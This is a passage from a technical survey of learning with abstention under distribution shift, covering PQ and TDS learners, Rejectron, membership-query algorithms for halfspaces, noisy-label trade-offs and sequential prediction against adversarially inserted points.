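| All halfspaces, realizable | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces, noisy labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces through the origin, realizable, each label on at least a share ε of P | Gaussian | poly(d)·2^poly(ℓ/ε) | d^poly(ℓ/ε) |
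| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform bits | d^((log s)^O(t)·log(1/ε)) | d^((log s)^O(t)·log(1/ε)) |

For all halfspaces with noisy labels, the exponents differ because PQ learning requires the stricter accuracy εη, but both running times are polynomial in d for a fixed ε.

The gap is wider for noisy halfspaces through the origin. With noise, the learner can find the hyperplane's direction only up to an angle of order λ. Suppose d is 100 and the angle is 0.03 radians, which corresponds to an error of 1%. Then about 25% of P consists of points on which at least one halfspace within this angle disagrees with the learner's, so a selector cannot reject them all. But each of these halfspaces disagrees with the learner's on at most about 1% of P. The TDS learner of Klivans and colleagues therefore checks that no single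 nearby halfspace disagrees on many test points. This check does not identify any points to reject.

For intersections of halfspaces, the faster TDS learner first finds a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the directions of all ℓ hyperplanes. It then builds a list of candidate intersections within that subspace that fit the training data. It accepts the test set if the candidates agree on most test points and further tests show that one candidate must be accurate on the test set. The time-consuming search takes place in the small subspace, so d enters the running time only as a polynomial factor with a fixed exponent.

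The remaining gaps are only weak evidence that the models differ, because they are between the best algorithms found so far. The gap for circuits looked just as large until someone found a better filter.

### Asking for labels before the test set arrives

When P is arbitrary, a fast PQ or TDS learner for halfspaces would solve long-standing open problems. Klivans and colleagues avoid this barrier by allowing membership queries, in which the learner chooses any input and asks for its correct label. The learner must make all its queries before it sees the test set. Otherwise it could request labels for the test points and learn on Q.

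With these queries, their algorithm PQ-learns halfspaces in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and log(1/δ), for every P and every Q. Suppose first that the hyperplane passes through the origin, so that the label is the sign of w·x for an unknown vector w of length 1. Scaling an input to length 1 does not change its label. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Stretch the training inputs with a Forster transform, which spreads them evenly over all directions, and scale them to length 1.
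2. Use queries to estimate w in the stretched space.
3. Accept every input that lies far enough from the estimated hyperplane, and label it by its side.
4. Remove the accepted inputs from the training sample and return to step 1, until at most a share ε/2 of the sample remains.

In step 2, the learner draws Gaussian points instead of using the training data. It asks for their labels (+1 or −1), multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. The components perpendicular to w cancel in expectation, so the expected average is in the direction of w, and it equals w if each coordinate has variance π/2. To get an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w, the learner needs on the order of (d/γ²)·log(d/δ) queries.

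In step 3, the learner accepts x if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. For an input of length 1, w·x differs from ŵ·x by at most γ/3, so if the learner accepts the input, both have the same sign and the label is correct. By the same bound, the learner accepts every such input with a margin |w·x| of at least γ.

### Forster transforms

Without step 1, the learner might accept nothing, because inputs from P may lie very close to the hyperplane. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001), and the label is the sign of the second coordinate. The margin is only 0.001, and it could be a billion times smaller for another P. Multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 and scaling to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with a margin of 0.71.

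The learner can do this without knowing w by applying a Forster transform, which is a linear map followed by scaling each input to length 1. The map is chosen so that the average of (u·x)² over the transformed inputs x is about 1/d for every vector u of length 1. A halfspace through the origin remains one, although w changes. To query a point in the stretched space, the learner maps it back to the original space and asks for the label there.

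The algorithm finds a transform for which the average of (w·x)² is at least 1/(2d), where w is the true direction in the stretched space. Inputs with a margin below 1/(2√d) contribute less than 1/(4d) to this average. The other inputs contribute the rest, and each has (w·x)² at most 1, so they make up at least 1/(4d) of all inputs. For d = 100, at least 0.25% of the inputs have a margin of 0.05 or more, however close they were to the hyperplane before the transform.

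Sometimes no such transform exists because too many inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, for example on one line in the plane. The algorithm then works inside a subspace of some dimension j that contains at least a fraction j/d of the remaining inputs, and accepts at least a fraction 1/(4j) of the inputs there. Each round therefore accepts at least a fraction 1/(4d) of all remaining training inputs, so the algorithm needs at most 4d·ln(2/ε) rounds, or about 1,500 for d = 100 and ε = 5%.

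A new record goes through the rounds in order and gets its label from the first round that accepts it. If no round does, the selector rejects it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates of w are accurate enough, and then every accepted prediction is correct, whatever Q is. The learner needs no test data. Klivans and colleagues point out that this meets the stricter demand of "reliable and probably useful" learning. The algorithm uses the training inputs only to keep the rejection rate on P low and ignores their labels.

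If the hyperplane does not pass through the origin, the learner appends a coordinate that always equals 1, which turns the rule into a halfspace through the origin in d + 1 dimensions. A query about a point (x, c) in the larger space becomes a query about x/c, with the answer reversed if c is negative. When c is close to 0, x/c lies very far from the origin.

### Which queries get around the hardness

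In the hardness proof based on DNF formulas, the true f could be any term of the formula, and every term labels all the training inputs negative. Anyone using a PQ learner to learn the formula could therefore answer "negative" to any query about an input that occurs under P. They could not answer queries about other inputs, because they do not know the terms.

The hardness proof fails only if the learner can query inputs that do not occur under P. If queries were limited to the support of P, PQ learning of halfspaces would remain as hard as before. In their introduction, Klivans and colleagues describe the queries as lying in the support of P, but their formal definition allows any point, and the algorithm relies on this when it queries Gaussian points.

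### Queries in testable learning without shift

Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, reached a more negative conclusion for testable learning with arbitrary labels. This model has no shift, and the learner may reject inputs that do not follow a reference distribution. They proved that if a testable learner with membership queries runs in time t, then some ordinary agnostic learner for the same reference distribution runs in time polynomial in t using only random examples. Queries can help much more without the testing requirement. When the inputs are uniformly random bits, membership queries allow polynomial-time learning of decision trees of polynomial size, while statistical-query algorithms without membership queries need time d^Ω(log d).

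The proof uses the testable learner to tell whether the labels on a set of examples follow a function in C or are coin tosses. The reduction answers each of the learner's queries with a coin toss and gives the learner only those examples whose labels match such coin tosses. If the labels are random, the remaining inputs still follow the reference distribution, so the learner must accept, but its classifier is wrong about half the time. If the labels follow a function in C, the learner either rejects or outputs an accurate classifier. These outcomes differ enough to tell the two cases apart, and an earlier result turns any algorithm that can distinguish them into an agnostic learner.

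Coin tosses are legitimate answers here because an agnostic learner cannot assume anything about labels outside the data. In the halfspace algorithm, f is a halfspace everywhere, so a label far from P reveals something about labels near P. Klivans and colleagues present the contrast as a separation between testable learning and TDS learning, but their learner also assumes noiseless labels, which accounts for much of the contrast. Even without shift, noise affects how useful queries are. Feldman (2009) found in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* that queries do not help agnostic learners that must work for every distribution, though they can help for a fixed one.

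Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries give at most a polynomial speed-up over testable learning from examples, but they have not proved it. For monotone functions under uniform bits, testable learning from examples alone takes a number of samples exponential in d, while agnostic learning takes time exponential in about √d. Their theorem does not rule out that queries could close this gap.

### How realistic the queries are

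Hospital A could not answer the queries because it would have to know how a treatment works on invented patients, some with negative blood pressure. A query may also assign −1.3 to a feature that records whether a patient smokes, coded as 0 or 1. Two halfspaces that agree on all possible patients can label such a query differently.

The number of queries is also a problem. For d = 100, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 1.5 billion queries per round and two trillion in total. A more careful algorithm might need far fewer, but restricting where the queries may lie can increase the number needed. According to Klivans and colleagues, earlier work showed that "reliable and probably useful" learners need exponentially many queries if these must stay within a ball of fixed radius.

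Queries are more plausible when a computer produces the labels. For example, an engineer who wants to replace a slow simulation with a fast linear rule can run the simulation on any input beforehand. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the simulation's output is exactly a halfspace over the whole space, including inputs that nobody would simulate in practice.

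## Error and abstention when labels are noisy

The query algorithm for halfspaces assumes that some halfspace labels every input correctly, which real patient records rarely satisfy. When no function in C is perfect, the two ways of refusing differ even if the learner has unlimited data and computing time. The benchmark is again the joint error λ. In the worst case, a PQ learner with rejection rate η has an error of order λ/η, while a TDS learner can keep its error to order λ on every test set it accepts. For λ = 1%, ignoring constants:

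| Learner | Rejected share of P | Errors as a share of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, η = 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Pointwise, η = 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Pointwise, η = 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Pointwise, η = 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Whole-set, if it accepts | 0% | 1% |

The sum η + λ/η is smallest when η = √λ, which is 10% here. At that value of η, the whole-set learner is ten times as accurate, but it may reject every record if Q differs from P at all.

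### One mislabelled group

Suppose hospital A's patients fall into 100 equally common groups, and each function in C is positive on at most one group. All of A's records are labeled negative. B's patients come from only ten of the groups, in equal shares, and the patients in one of these ten are positive. A's labels for that group are all wrong, perhaps because of a faulty lab test. The function that is positive on exactly this group differs from the labels on 1% of A's records and none of B's, so λ is 1%.

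The learner cannot tell from the data which of the ten groups is the positive one. If it answers "negative" for all ten, it errs on 10% of Q. If it rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of P. Each group it rejects raises the rejection rate on P by one percentage point and lowers the expected error on Q by one percentage point, so the two rates always sum to 10%. Answering "positive" is worse, because it is wrong for nine groups out of ten. More records from A do not help, because they repeat the same wrong labels.

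The same example gives the trade-off for other rejection rates. If each group has probability λ under P, and Q is spread over 2η/λ groups, then a learner with rejection rate η can reject at most half of those groups, so its expected error is at least λ/(4η).

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a lower bound for a class C of VC dimension 1. Suppose a function f* in C mislabels a share s of the training distribution P and a share t of the test distribution Q. For every learner and every sample size, some choice of P, Q and labels makes the expected sum of error and rejection rate at least √(s/8), or 3.5% for s = 1%. The sum can also be forced up to t, with no square root. Wrong training labels can therefore raise the sum more than wrong test labels, because Q can concentrate on the places where the training labels are wrong.

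A TDS learner avoids this problem because it can refuse all of B's records in the example. The total variation distance is 90%, so the learner does not have to accept them. If B's patients came from all 100 groups instead, it would have to accept, but the positive group would then make up only 1% of Q. Answering "negative" everywhere would give an error of 1%, which is λ. The error still depends on λ because the learner cannot tell which group is positive.

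A PQ learner cannot refuse the whole test set, because its rejection rate would then be 100%. Hospital B could run a TDS learner first and use a PQ learner only if the TDS learner refuses the test set. This gives an error of order λ whenever the TDS learner accepts, but does not improve the worst case.

### Rejectron with a smaller weight

Rejectron nearly matches the lower bound if Λ, its penalty for classifiers that disagree with h on training points, is much smaller than the n + 1 it uses for noiseless labels. With noisy labels, f* may disagree with h on some training points, so the algorithm has to allow a few disagreements.

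In the example with 100 groups, h is negative everywhere. A rival that is positive on one of B's ten groups disagrees with h on 10% of the test points and 1% of the training points, so its score is 10% − Λ·1%. With Λ = 5, the score is 5%, which is above the stopping limit of ε = 1%, so Rejectron rejects all ten groups one after another. With Λ = 20, the score is −10%, so Rejectron accepts all ten.

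Λ limits the rejections because the share of test points on which a winning rival disagrees with h is at least Λ times the share of training points on which it does. Rejectron can reject each test point only once, so over all rounds it rejects at most 1/Λ of the training sample.

The error bound again uses f* as a possible rival. Suppose f* mislabels a share s of the training sample. Since h makes no more errors there than f* does, the two disagree on at most a share 2s of that sample. When Rejectron stops, the score of f* is at most ε, so the accepted points on which h and f* disagree make up at most a share ε + 2Λs of the test sample. Adding the test errors of f* gives the bound on the error of h.

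For fresh points and a large enough sample, the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues gives, apart from terms that vanish as n grows,

η ≤ 2/Λ and err_Q(h, S) ≤ 8Λs + 2t.

A rejection rate of η thus comes with an error of order s/η + t. For s = 1% and t = 0, the recommended weight Λ is about 3.5, and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 28% and the rejection rate at most 57%. Getting both bounds below 6% requires a training error s of about 0.01%. The learner also has to know s in advance to choose Λ, whereas an ordinary agnostic learner doesn't need to know it.

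### When the noise is random

The square root comes from labels that are systematically wrong in some region. Goldwasser and colleagues also studied Massart noise, in which each training label flips independently with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds some limit ν below 1/2. If errors on Q are measured against the true function f, the learner can do as well as it would with noiseless labels.

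The learner first trains a classifier on a large extra sample from P. Since every label is more likely right than wrong, f has the lowest expected error on the noisy labels, and a classifier that disagrees with f on a share p of P has expected error at least (1 − 2ν)·p higher. With enough data, the trained classifier therefore agrees with f almost everywhere on P. The learner then uses this classifier to relabel n fresh training inputs, probably without any mistakes, and runs Rejectron on them.

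The extra sample is very large, of order d_VC·n²/(δ²(1 − 2ν)²). For d_VC = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 5% and ν = 10%, this is about 60 trillion examples, ignoring constants. More data can solve the problem in principle, unless the same faulty test mislabels every patient in a group.

### From whole-set to pointwise rejection with noise

Klivans and colleagues extended their 2026 reduction to noisy labels. Given a TDS learner with error O(λ) + ε, it produces a PQ learner with

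error O(λ/η + ε) and rejection rate O(η + ε)

for any η the user chooses. As in the noiseless version, TDSBoost runs the TDS learner separately on the inputs that reach each node of its network.

Label noise is a problem because λ can be much larger at a node than overall. Suppose the ten groups from the example end up at one node. P and Q are identical there, so the TDS learner must accept. But the mislabelled group, which was 1% of A's records, makes up 10% of the training data at this node. The local joint error is 10%, and the TDS learner's error guarantee is no better than that order.

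The modified algorithm adds one check, which rejects every input that reaches a node if p ≤ η·q, where p and q are the probabilities that an input from P and an input from Q reach that node. The values of q across the leaves add up to at most 1, so this check rejects at most a fraction η of P in total. With η = 10%, it rejects the node with the ten groups. With η = 5%, it keeps the node, and B has to accept an error of order 10%.

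At the remaining leaves, q is less than p/η. Suppose f* mislabels a share s′ of the training data and a share t′ of the test data at such a leaf. The TDS learner's errors there, as a share of all of Q, are then of order

q·(s′ + t′) + q·ε ≤ (p·s′)/η + q·t′ + q·ε.

Over these leaves, the p·s′ terms sum to at most the total training error of f*, and the q·t′ terms sum to at most its total test error. The result is at most λ/η + ε. No PQ learner with rejection rate η can have error below order λ/η, so a better reduction could improve only the constants and the running time. The number of calls to the TDS learner grows like m⁶, up to logarithmic factors, where m is that learner's sample size, so m = 1,000 gives roughly 10¹⁸ calls.

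Rejectron also reaches order λ/η with an agnostic learner as its oracle, but it needs the best function in C at every step. The reduction works even with a TDS learner whose error is several times λ and whose classifier lies outside C.

The two models are no longer equivalent in accuracy, because turning the new PQ learner back into a whole-set learner gives an error of order √λ instead of λ.

### A fixed price per abstention

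PQ learning measures errors on Q and rejections on P. Chow's older model charges for both on the test set. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, applied it to arbitrary shift ("OOD" means out-of-distribution). An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed price ρ. If a doctor's review costs a twentieth as much as a wrong treatment, ρ is 5%. The learner tries to minimise

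loss = ρ · (share of Q on which it abstains) + (share of Q on which it answers wrongly).

Min-Max Abstention starts with a classifier h from C that fits the training data, then assigns each test point a probability of abstaining. The worst case for any such assignment is the function in C that agrees with all the training labels and gives the largest loss. The algorithm chooses the assignment whose worst-case loss is smallest. This is a convex optimisation problem, and an oracle that finds the best-fitting function in C can compute the worst case, much as in Rejectron's search for a rival.

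Considering one function at a time prevents needless abstention. In the earlier example with intervals and only negative training examples, a learner that abstained whenever a label was undetermined might abstain on everything, even if P = Q. But any single interval consistent with the data fits inside one gap between training points. If no gap holds more than 0.1% of the test points, answering "negative" everywhere gives a loss of at most 0.1%, while abstaining everywhere gives a loss of ρ.

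For noiseless labels and samples of size n, the expected loss is at most

ρ·TV(P, Q) + 2·d_VC·log₂(3n)/n.

Suppose the learner knew which test points belong to the part of Q that exceeds P. Abstaining on those points would add ρ·TV(P, Q) to the loss. The remaining points would look like data from P, on which functions that fit the training sample rarely disagree. The algorithm cannot identify those points, but its worst-case loss over the functions it considers is no higher than that of this plan, and the true f is one of those functions.

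For d_VC = 10 and n = 100,000, the second term is 0.36%, whereas Rejectron's theorem allowed errors of up to about 20%. The main reason for the difference is that the second term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Another reason is that the new bound holds only on average, and a bound that holds with high probability must add a term of order ρ/√n. The lower bound for PQ learning does not apply here, because it relies on a Q that covers a tiny part of P. For such a Q, the distance between P and Q is nearly 1, and under the new guarantee the learner can abstain on all of Q for a loss of ρ. Kalai and Kanade also show that their guarantees imply PQ bounds similar to Rejectron's, but not the converse.

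As before, a bound based on total variation distance can be too pessimistic. In the mushroom example, where one of Q's ten species is new, the distance is 91%. With ρ = 10%, the bound is 9.1% + 0.36%, or about 9.5%. A second bound counts only the part of Q that exceeds k times P, and multiplies the last term by k. With k = 10, only the new species exceeds 10 times P, and the bound falls to 1% + 3.6% = 4.6%.

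The same low loss can come from different rates of error and abstention. With ρ = 5%, a learner with a loss of 0.5% may mislabel 0.5% of the records, or it may make no errors and abstain on 10%. PQ learning bounds error and abstention separately. Predicting on a new record also takes more computation, because the learner adds the record to the test set and runs the whole algorithm again.

Assigning a loss to abstention does not remove the problem of noise. In the example with 100 groups, only the function that is negative everywhere agrees with all of A's labels. The algorithm therefore calculates no risk in answering, labels all of B's patients negative and errs on 10% of them. Abstaining on everyone would have given a loss of only 5%. The guarantee of a loss of about 4.5% does not apply, because it requires f to agree with the training labels.

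Kalai and Kanade do allow noise in linear regression, where the learner predicts a number. They assume that the label's average at each input x is w·x for some fixed vector w, so the noise averages out, as it does with random label flips. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and that average. Its expected value is at most ρ·TV(P, Q) plus a term of order (log n)/√n, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time without an oracle.

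### Removing the extra training error

A TDS learner's error is of order λ, but the usual guarantee is slightly larger than λ itself. On every accepted test set, it is

err_Q(h) ≤ λ + opt + ε,

where opt is the smallest training error in C. Since opt is at most λ, this is at most 2λ + ε. The extra term arises because the learner picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. This classifier and f* may err on different training points, and their disagreement can carry over to Q.

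If P and Q are equal and have the same labels, λ is 2·opt, so the guarantee becomes 3·opt + ε, whereas an agnostic learner achieves opt + ε. If the best function in the class errs on 1% of the data, these bounds are 3% + ε and 1% + ε.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos removed the extra term with a new benchmark. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h is

SMA(h) = the maximum, over all f in C, of Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − err_P(f).

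If it is at most ε, then h disagrees with each f on the test inputs at most ε more often than f errs on the training data. The definition involves no test labels. To bound the test error, apply it to f*:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(f*) + Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f*(x)] ≤ err_Q(f*) + err_P(f*) + SMA(h) = λ + SMA(h).

Suppose C contains only the rules "always positive" and "always negative", 70% of A's records are positive, and all of B's are negative. Then λ is 70%, attained by "always negative". The rule with the fewest training errors is "always positive", so opt is 30%. This rule's error rate on B's patients is 100%, which equals λ + opt. Suppose instead that h predicts "positive" at random with probability 70%. It differs from "always positive" 30% of the time and from "always negative" 70% of the time, which match the two rules' training errors. So SMA(h) is 0, and h errs on 70% of B's patients, which equals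 λ.

The random classifier has a better worst case than "always positive", but it would make more errors if B's labels were distributed like A's, 42% compared with 30%. Both rates are below λ, which would be 60%.

A learner can build such a classifier h in two phases. First, it uses an agnostic learner to find a function f that disagrees with h too often on the training data, and moves h towards f. It repeats this until no such f remains. When there is no shift, this phase already makes SMA(h) small. Second, it compares low-degree moments and Chow parameters on P and Q, and rejects the test set if they differ. Stavropoulos shows that this method preserves the known running times for classes with sandwiching polynomials.

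SMA(h) is exactly the largest amount by which err_Q(h) can exceed λ over all possible labellings of the test inputs. Requiring SMA(h) ≤ ε is therefore the same as dropping opt from the old guarantee and requiring the resulting guarantee to hold for all labellings at once.

### Lower bounds and sample size

Under the old guarantee, TDS learners for halfspaces under a Gaussian P took time d^Õ(1/ε²), but the known lower bound was only about d^(log(1/ε)). Much stronger lower bounds exist for agnostic learning, but they apply only to error opt + ε, not 3·opt + ε. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, an error of 1.01·opt + ε is possible in polynomial time.

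The new requirement closes part of this gap. When P = Q, a learner must find a multiaccurate classifier, and Casacuberta and colleagues showed in 2026 how to turn an algorithm that does this with accuracy ε into an agnostic learner with accuracy of order √ε. Statistical-query algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε) to learn halfspaces agnostically with accuracy √ε, so the same bound holds for TDS learning with shift multiaccuracy. For ε = 5%, ignoring constants, the exponent must be at least 20, and the best known algorithm has an exponent of 400. A learner that meets only the older guarantee could still be faster.

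Stavropoulos also showed that the number of examples the new kind of learner needs, ignoring running time, depends on the Rademacher complexity of C under P. This complexity is the best correlation that a function in C achieves with random ±1 labels on m inputs drawn from P, averaged over the draws of inputs and labels. It is 1 if C can fit every pattern of labels and close to 0 if C can fit hardly any. If it is at most ε at sample size m, a sample of order m times a polynomial in 1/ε is enough. If it is still well above ε at size m, every learner needs at least about √m examples, provided that C contains the constant functions and the opposite of each of its functions.

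Monotone functions show how large this number can be. In a random sample of 100,000 strings of 100 bits, there is almost certainly no pair in which one string has a 1 wherever the other does. Every labeling of the strings then fits some monotone function, so the complexity at this sample size is almost exactly 1. It stays high until m is exponential in d.

The lower bound holds even when the training labels are noise-free. Suppose every training label is positive and the learner accepts. The rule "always positive" has no training errors, so h must be positive on nearly all of Q. Each f in C is then negative at most slightly more often on Q than on P, and the same is true of its negation. Accepting therefore certifies that every function in C has nearly the same average under P and Q. This is the identity-testing problem of Bun and colleagues, who had already shown that Rademacher complexity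 governs its sample size.

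## Abstaining on test points that arrive one at a time

Rejectron and the TDS learners decide only after seeing a batch of unlabelled test points. Hospital B often cannot wait for a batch, because today's patient needs treatment before next month's patients arrive. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) therefore introduced a model in which the learner must answer or refuse each point as it arrives.

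### The protocol

At the start, an adversary picks a distribution P and a labelling function f in C. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary either inserts a point of its choice or lets nature draw one from P. It must decide before it sees the draw.
2. The learner sees the point x and either predicts its label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label f(x).

The learner's total error is

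(wrong predictions in all rounds) + (abstentions on genuine points),

where the genuine points are those from P. Refusing an inserted point is free, but the learner never finds out which points the adversary inserted. There may be any number of them, though their labels are always correct.

Unlike a PQ learner, this learner has no clean training sample. It trains on the earlier rounds, and most of those points may come from the adversary. But it receives the correct label after every round. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this feedback is realistic. A computer can guess which branch of a program comes next and start working on it, or wait until the program has evaluated the condition. The evaluation reveals the right branch in either case. A wrong guess wastes work,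 while waiting gives up a possible speed-up.

### Thresholds with and without abstention

Suppose C consists of the rules "positive from t upward". If all points come from P, a learner that always answers makes about log T mistakes in T rounds. But an adversary can keep inserting the midpoint between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. Both labels are possible there, so a learner that must answer can do no better than guess at random, making about half a million mistakes in a million rounds.

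A learner that abstains in this gap never makes a mistake and refuses few genuine points. Among the first n genuine points, only the highest negative and the lowest positive can lie in the gap that the others leave. By symmetry, the newest is one of these two with probability at most 2/n. Over T rounds, the expected number of refused genuine points is therefore at most about 2·ln T, or 28 for a million rounds. Inserted points cannot increase this number, because their correct labels only narrow the gap.

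For intervals, never making a mistake is again too strict a goal, because the learner would have to abstain on every new point while all known labels are negative. It does better to predict "negative" until its first mistake, which reveals a positive point. After that, it abstains only in the two gaps between the known positive points and the nearest known negative point on each side. The general algorithms also make a prediction when a mistake would be very informative, and abstain otherwise.

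### When the learner knows P

If the learner knows P, it can measure how much a mistake would teach it. Let V be the set of functions in C that the learner still considers possible. V shatters k points if its functions can label them in all 2^k ways. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh points from P, with ρ₀(V) = 1. Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one potential,

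Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d_VC·ρ_d_VC(V),

where the learner chooses β. For a new point x, let V₀ and V₁ be the functions in V that label x negative and positive. The learner abstains if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above ¾·Θ(V). Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger potential.

After a mistake, the learner keeps only the functions that give x its correct label. Their potential is the smaller of the two, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d_VC and never drops below 1, because f always remains in V. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

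d_VC·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

Abstentions on genuine points are rare. If V₀ and V₁ both shatter the same k points, then V shatters those points together with x. So both potentials can be large only if x belongs to unusually many shattered sets of k + 1 points. Θ(V) weights sets of that size by an extra factor of β, which limits how common they are, so a point from P triggers an abstention with probability at most 2/β.

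With β = T, the learner abstains on at most two genuine points on average. For d_VC = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most 480 mistakes, however many points the adversary inserts. The 2023 algorithm by Goel, Hanneke and colleagues tracked one value of k at a time, which led to bounds of d_VC²·log T mistakes and 6·d_VC abstentions, or about 1,400 and 60 for the same d_VC and number of rounds.

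For thresholds, the new learner abstains only when the gap has probability below 1/β under P. When the gap is larger, it predicts a label, and each mistake at least halves the gap. The midpoint attack therefore causes about 20 mistakes in a million rounds.

Knowing P is a strong assumption because the algorithm needs exact shattering probabilities. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that naively estimating the probabilities used by the 2023 algorithm would take T^O(d_VC) samples. A clean training sample of ordinary size is therefore not enough to apply these bounds.

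### When P is unknown

Edelman and Goel proved that not knowing P makes the problem harder, even for a class of VC dimension 1. The inputs in their construction are the nodes of a tree, and each function in C is positive on one path from the root to a leaf and negative everywhere else. The rounds form about √T blocks. In each block, the points are random children of one node on the true path, and exactly one of that node's roughly √T children is positive. The points in one randomly chosen block are genuine, and the adversary inserts the rest.

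The learner cannot tell which block is genuine. If it abstains, the point is genuine with probability about 1/√T. If it answers "negative" before seeing the positive child, it is wrong with about the same probability. Either choice adds about 1/√T to the expected error per round, so the total error is of order √T. When P is known, the total error grows only with log T.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues had already matched this bound up to logarithmic factors for classes of VC dimension 1, and they also had an algorithm for axis-aligned rectangles. Edelman and Goel added one for halfspaces in the plane, with an error of about T^(2/3). An attacker who adds correctly labelled training points can defeat non-abstaining learners of such halfspaces, but that attack uses many inserted points against a single test point, so it causes the sequential learner only one error.

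Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension. Its error is of order T^(3/4), up to factors of d_VC² and logarithms. The algorithm combines many learners, each trained on a different selection of past points, so that at least one selection contains only genuine points. The guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all insertions in advance.

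In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues lowered the error to order √(d_VC·T) and proved that this is optimal up to a constant. Their learner counts the sets of past points that could still be labeled in every possible way if it knew only the labels of all the other points. It does this rather than estimate the shattering probabilities from past points, because an adversary could distort those estimates by inserting thousands of copies of one point. A set of k points adds β^k to the potential, and the learner applies the same three-quarters rule as before.

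This potential can grow by a factor of 1 + β in every round, which allows on the order of β·T mistakes. The expected number of genuine points refused is of order d_VC/β. Setting β = √(d_VC/T) balances the two, and the error per round is then of order √(d_VC/T), the same rate that Rejectron achieves with T training examples.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart because of their constants. For d_VC = 10 and a million rounds, the upper bound on mistakes is about 21,500, while the lower bound on total error is only about 3.

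The proof relies on imagining the genuine points in a different order while the inserted points stay the same. An adaptive adversary, which reacts to earlier points and answers, would have inserted different points. The table shows the best bounds as of November 2026, with mistakes and refusals balanced when P is unknown and logarithmic factors omitted in the second and fourth rows:

| P | Adversary | Class | Mistakes | Refused genuine points |
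|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | adaptive | any finite d_VC | O(d_VC·log T) | at most 2 |
| Unknown | adaptive | VC dimension 1 | √T | √T |
| Unknown | oblivious | any finite d_VC | O(√(d_VC·T)) | O(√(d_VC·T)) |
| Unknown | adaptive | halfspaces in d coordinates | √T + d⁵ | d⁵·√T |

For 100 coordinates, d⁵ is ten billion, so the last bound is useless until T exceeds 10²⁰. It is not known whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive adversary when P is unknown. Finding fast algorithms is also an open problem, since computing the potentials typically takes time exponential in d_VC. All these results assume noiseless labels, but *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends the model to noisy ones.

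### Imitating an expert until it is time to stop

So far, the learner's answers have not affected which genuine points come next. But each action a self-driving car takes changes the situation it faces next. *Learning When to Stop* adapts PQ learning to this case.

Before deployment, the learner receives recordings of one expert in two environments. The training recordings contain states and actions, such as camera images and the driver's steering. The test recordings contain only states, such as public dashcam footage from a new city. The dynamics, or how the next state depends on the current state and action, may differ arbitrarily between the two environments. The learner therefore has a batch of unlabelled test data, but it must still decide at each step whether to act or stop.

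It outputs a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a stopping rule. Two conditions must hold:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the learner stops before the end of a run with probability at most ε.
- **Soundness:** in the test environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's, under the same stopping rule, by at most ε.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows for policies that involve no randomness:

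1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all the recorded actions, and pick one of them, π₀.
2. Choose a set of validators from the remaining policies. For any other remaining policy, some validator should disagree with π₀ at least as early as that policy does, on nearly all test recordings.
3. Follow π₀ and stop as soon as a validator would act differently.

The expert's policy is among those that remain, so the learner nearly always stops before π₀ chooses a different action from the expert's. Until then, the learner acts as the expert would have, and the expert's recordings are a fair sample of the states the learner meets.

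A small set of validators is enough. Suppose K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the challenger is the first to disagree with π₀ with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that there is a way to draw K validators so that the same bound holds for every challenger. For a tolerance of 5% and a failure probability of 5%, the algorithm combines seven sets of 40 validators, however long the run is and however many policies there are.

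With n recordings of each kind and a finite class Π, the stopping rate and the excess cost (as a fraction of the largest possible cost of a run) are both at most of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the best policy in Π differs from the expert in a fraction Δ of runs, a modified algorithm bounds both by order √Δ + (log|Π|/n)^(1/5), up to logarithmic factors. The √Δ term resembles the √λ in PQ learning with noisy labels, and the other term shrinks more slowly with n than the earlier bound.

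An expert that acts partly at random is harder to imitate, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing at any of them. In this case the learner adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' action probabilities at each step, and stops when the total exceeds a threshold θ. Even for runs of a single step, a learner that must choose its policy from Π needs on the order of 1/ε³ labelled recordings, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies.

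The soundness condition does not cover what happens after the stop. A car could meet it by giving up control just before a sharp bend, at a speed no driver could handle. *Learning When to Stop* therefore also bounds the cost of the whole run when the expert takes over.

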